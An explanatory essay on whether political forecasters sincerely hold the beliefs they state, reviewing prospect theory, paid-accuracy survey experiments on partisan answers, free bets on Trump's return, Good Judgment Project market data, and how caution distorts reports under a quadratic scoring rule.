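Prospect theory can explain why a sincere forecaster refuses every stake, but it does not show that refusing is sensible. If the forecaster weights the 2 percent risk as 6 percent because they misjudge it, they are making a mistake by their own standards. If they know the risk is 2 percent and dislike such risks anyway, it is harder to say what they have got wrong.

One reason to call it a mistake is that the choice can depend on how the forecaster describes the same money. Suppose the forecaster receives 100 contracts on the favorite as a gift and starts to think of them as $100. Selling them for $95 then looks like a certain loss of $5, which has a value of −9.3. Keeping them means a 2 percent chance of losing $100, which has a value of −8.1. The theory therefore predicts that the forecaster will keep contracts they would refuse to buy for $95 in cash, although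 the possible results are identical.

Like Samuelson's colleague, the forecaster might refuse one bet but accept many. With the same parameters, fifty independent bets of this kind, judged together, have a value of about +49.

But losing a bet can cause distress beyond the loss of money. The forecaster gives up $3 on average to avoid a 2 percent chance of losing, so refusing makes sense if that distress is as bad as losing another $150, which is a lot for a $95 bet. For a single 95-cent contract, the figure is only $1.50, and many people would pay that much to avoid the embarrassment of having been wrong. If the embarrassment is the same whatever the stake, it is a better reason to refuse a 95-cent bet than a $9,500 one.

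## Whether money at stake makes people less certain about politics

Under prospect theory, a forecaster can refuse the 95-cent contract while sincerely believing that the outcome is 98 percent likely. Caplan would say that the forecaster never quite believed it and admits this once an error would cost money. If he is right about people in general, their political answers should become less extreme when researchers pay for accuracy. Political scientists have run versions of that test since 2004, mostly to find out whether Democrats and Republicans really disagree about facts or are just cheering for their own side.

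### Paying for correct answers

In surveys, supporters of the president's party usually describe the economy as healthier than its opponents do. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether money would change that. During George W. Bush's presidency, they surveyed nationally representative samples of 618 people just before the 2004 election and 1,511 people in the spring of 2008. Each person answered five questions about figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. A randomly chosen group earned $1 per correct answer in 2004, and another earned $2 per correct answer in 2008.

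The researchers compared wrong answers that made a person's party look good with wrong answers that made it look bad. Without payment, 39.6 percent of partisans' answers were wrong in their party's favor and 28.1 percent were wrong against it, a gap of 11.5 points. Payment cut the gap to 6.1 points, mostly because people got more answers right. The margin of error is wide, so the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to nearly the whole gap.

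In 2008, a third group got no money but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was important. The gap was 3.4 points with the message, 3.8 with the $2 payment and 9.9 with neither. The theory that people back down because they have something to lose does not easily explain this result, since asking people to be careful removed some of the exaggeration with no money at stake.

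Money and the message both led well-informed people to give fewer flattering answers, but made no difference to people who knew little about politics. Both effects also seemed to be about half as large when the questions mentioned Bush by name, though that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, payment may have less effect on political bets, which usually name a politician or a party.

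In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments and paid people for saying "don't know" as well as for correct answers. Small payments of both kinds sharply narrowed the gap between the parties' answers. People often recognized that they did not know the answer.

Paying people to say "don't know" helps measure their confidence. Someone who gets $1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one should give their best guess, whether they are 30 or 99 percent sure of it. If "don't know" paid 25 cents, a person who cares only about the average payoff would answer only when at least 25 percent sure. If it paid 95 cents, answering would mean risking 95 cents to gain 5, the same terms as the contract in the running example.

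In 23 American tests, paying people for correct answers on political topics narrowed the gap between the parties by about a third on average. So people do exaggerate some of what they say about politics, but most of the gap usually remains when they are paid.

### Free bets on Trump's return

Paying people for correct answers works best when everyone accepts the same standard for what is correct. Someone who thinks fraud decided the 2020 election, and expects the researcher to disagree, might give the researcher's answer to collect the money. Graham and Yair avoided this problem in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (2022) by letting people bet on future events.

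In late November 2020, after Donald Trump had lost the election, 1,049 people, nearly all Republicans, predicted who would be president on January 21. Each person then chose one of two free tickets for a $100 drawing. One could win only if Joe Biden was president that day, and the other only if Trump was. Among the Republicans, 26.6 percent predicted Trump, but only 20.9 percent chose his ticket. The share picking Trump was therefore about a fifth lower when a prize was involved.

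The second experiment, in July 2021, used a rumor that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Half of the 4,885 participants said whether he would, and the other half chose a ticket for a $500 drawing. Among Republicans, 14.9 percent predicted his return without a prize and 14.5 percent with one, so the prize made almost no difference.

Graham and Yair also asked people to be honest, and used a method that hid individual answers. Neither noticeably changed how many Republicans said that fraud had decided the election. Northwestern University's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share* describes a study that surveyed the same people eight times during and after the 2020 campaign. Its researchers also concluded that people really believed the falsehoods they shared.

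These results help explain the post-election prices that Vitalik Buterin bet against. A fifth of the Republicans in this sample chose Trump's ticket when they could have had Biden's for free, so some of the people on the other side of Buterin's bets were probably sincere.

However, if every participant had an equal chance at a single prize, a winning ticket was worth only about 10 cents in either experiment, so anyone who enjoyed backing Trump could do it cheaply. Both tickets also offered the same prize, so a person who was 51 percent sure should have made the same choice as one who was 99 percent sure. The experiments could therefore show whether people were predicting something they thought unlikely, but not whether someone who said 98 percent actually believed 93.

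Graham and Yair examined confidence separately. About half of the people who said that fraud had decided the election were confident of it, and the rest found it plausible but were not convinced. People can answer sincerely and still sound much surer than they are, as with those who told Caplan they were "sure".

### Conflicting results after the 2024 election

After Trump won in 2024, Democrats began reporting much more pessimism about the economy, and Republicans much more optimism. Two experiments in the spring of 2025 tested whether they meant it. Both recruited people through the survey platform Prolific, but they led to nearly opposite conclusions.

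Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes the first, which Graham ran in April and May. More than 2,800 people predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released, and some could earn $2 for a correct number. Those who could earn money spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but the gap between the parties stayed about the same. Republicans' predictions were more optimistic than Democrats' by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, a drop that could easily be chance. Graham told Dolan that he was not surprised, because about 40 percent of published estimates in this field show no clear effect.

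Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, found that paying people for accuracy brought the parties' inflation forecasts much closer together. They asked about 1,000 people in September 2024, and about as many in March 2025, to forecast inflation over the following year. Some were promised a flat $4 a year later, and others up to $10 depending on their accuracy. The researchers in effect lined up each party's forecasts from lowest to highest and averaged the distance between corresponding forecasts. In March 2025, that distance was 18.2 points with the flat payment and 6.1 with payment for accuracy, a drop of about two-thirds. The drop in the earlier survey was about three-quarters.

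Much of this came from extreme forecasts. In March 2025, the average Democratic forecast was 14.9 percent inflation when forecasters weren't paid for accuracy and 6.3 percent when they were, but the median fell only from 5 percent to 4. The Republican median rose from 1.8 percent to 2, so the gap between the medians shrank by less than 40 percent. The range covering the middle half of Democrats' forecasts narrowed from 12 points to 3.

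This is roughly what Caplan would expect, since people gave fewer wild answers when they were paid for accuracy. But some of those answers may have been careless rather than partisan. Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) found in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* that paying for accuracy reduced overall disagreement about inflation by a third. Carelessness cannot easily explain everything, though, because payment moderated forecasts most among supporters of the party out of power (Republicans under Biden and Democrats under Trump).

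The two experiments' results may differ partly because a forecast for the coming year leaves more room for wild guesses than a figure due out soon. Graham also paid only $2, and only for a correct number, while Rholes and Wabitsch paid more. A less extreme forecast is not necessarily less confident, since someone can lower an inflation forecast from 15 percent to 6 and be just as certain of the new number.

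### Traders who also stated their beliefs

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, came closer to measuring confidence. It randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a prediction market with 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal in the South China Sea before 2014. With each order, traders also had to state how likely they thought the event was, from 0 to 100.

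The traders' orders mostly agreed with their stated beliefs. Only 16 percent of orders would have lost money on average if the trader's stated probability were right, as when someone who says 45 percent offers to pay 65 cents. The figure was 13 percent for orders that opened a new position and 28 percent for those that reversed an existing one. Some traders may have accepted a slightly poor price to lock in a gain.

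The team then compared market prices with the stated probabilities, using the Brier score. The score adds up squared errors and runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 2.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent fifth | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on people with good records | 0.217 |
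| The same, moved away from 50 percent | 0.210 |

The simple average did much worse than the price. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports the same ranking from a larger trial, in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events and separate groups traded or stated probabilities. After all the adjustments, the stated probabilities were slightly more accurate than the price, but the difference could be due to chance.

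A simple average of the price and the adjusted probabilities was better than the price alone on 85 percent of the questions, an improvement too large to put down to chance. The traders therefore knew something that their trades had not fully put into the price. They need not have been afraid to bet, because the last price in a quiet market can be out of date, and the price gives extra weight to people who have been right before only if they trade more.

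The final adjustment squares the odds, so an average of 90 percent, or 9 to 1, becomes 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent. It has the same form as the correction Le fitted to prices on Kalshi and Polymarket. Here it made the stated probabilities slightly more accurate but did not improve the accuracy of the market price. So the group's average was, if anything, too close to 50 percent, although many members may have been overconfident in opposite directions.

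This market is a weak test of how people behave when they could lose money, because its traders couldn't lose any. Anyone who took part in at least 25 questions got a $250 gift card regardless of performance, and beyond that traders competed for status. Traders also gave a probability only when they placed an order, so if someone thought an event was 98 percent likely, saw a price of 95 and didn't place an order, that estimate would not have been recorded.

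### How caution distorts a paid forecast

Experimenters can also pay people directly for the accuracy of their probabilities. A common method is the quadratic scoring rule, which reduces the payment by the square of the error. If the most a forecaster can earn is $100 and they report a probability of *r*, the payment is

$100 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] if the event happens, and

$100 × [1 − *r*²] if it does not.

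A forecaster who cares only about the average payment does best to report exactly what they believe, but a small exaggeration costs little. With a maximum payment of $100, reporting a probability that is *d* away from the true belief costs $100 × *d*² on average, so someone who believes 95 percent and reports 98 loses 9 cents. With a maximum of $2, they lose less than a fifth of a cent. Yet that three-point gap could fully explain why they refuse the contract at 95 cents.

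A cautious forecaster may report less confidence than they have, as a form of insurance. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 98 percent likely. Reporting 98 percent pays $99.96 if the event happens and $3.96 if it does not, while reporting 90 percent pays $99 or $19. The lower report reduces the average payment by 64 cents but pays about $15 more if the event does not happen.

If *q* is the forecaster's belief and *u*′ is the value of an extra dollar, the best report satisfies

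*r* / (1 − *r*) = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × [*u*′(money if the event happens) / *u*′(money if it does not)]

When *q* is above 50 percent, the forecaster has more money if the event happens. An extra dollar is then worth less to a cautious person, so the last fraction is below 1 and the reported odds are lower than the odds they believe. When *q* is below 50 percent, the fraction is above 1 and the reported odds are too high. Caution therefore pulls every report toward 50 percent, where the payment is the same whether or not the event happens.

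The next table is for a forecaster with logarithmic utility who believes an outcome is 98 percent likely. The size of the effect depends on how much other money the forecaster has in mind.

| Other money the forecaster counts | Best report |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 98.0% |
| $100 | 96.3% |
| None | 90.2% |

Someone who is 98 percent sure and thinks of the payment as part of their savings has almost no reason to report a lower number. If they think only about the payment, they will report about 90 percent. A researcher might take the lower number as proof that the person was exaggerating when they first said 98 percent, even though their belief never changed.

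Researchers can correct for this by paying forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize. A score of 99.96 then gives a 99.96 percent chance of $100, instead of $99.96 in cash. The forecaster ends up with either $100 or nothing, so hedging cannot secure a sum in between. An honest report gives an overall chance of 98.04 percent, compared with 97.40 percent for a report of 90, and even a very cautious person should prefer the higher chance. Researchers can also measure how far each person's reports depart from known odds, such as those of dice rolls, and adjust their political forecasts to remove the same bias. Neither correction is perfect for people who misjudge or overweight small chances, as in prospect theory.

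The experiments on political answers paid rewards, so a mistake left nobody poorer. The risk of losing $95 of their own money might make people think harder than the risk of missing a $2 bonus. None of these experiments recorded a forecaster refusing to risk a large stake for a small gain on a political question.

Two choices could show why someone refuses. In the first, the forecaster can take a sure $95 or a ticket that pays $100 if the favored candidate wins, much like deciding whether to buy 100 contracts at 95 cents. In the second, they choose between that ticket and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 95 black balls and 5 others is black. Both tickets offer the same prize, so an ordinary dislike of risk does not favor either. If an experimenter makes the same offers to everyone and pays everyone on the same day, the offers are not a sign of inside knowledge and delay does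 not affect the choices.

A forecaster who takes the sure $95 but prefers the candidate's ticket to the urn's believes the candidate has a better than 95 percent chance and is being cautious. A forecaster who prefers the urn's ticket probably thinks the candidate's chance is lower than they said, unless they have a personal stake in the result, like the government employee who expects to be laid off if the incumbent loses. If the employee believes the incumbent has a 98 percent chance of winning, and a dollar would be worth three times as much to them after a layoff, the urn's ticket is worth $98.80 to them and the incumbent's is worth only $98, so they should choose the urn's.
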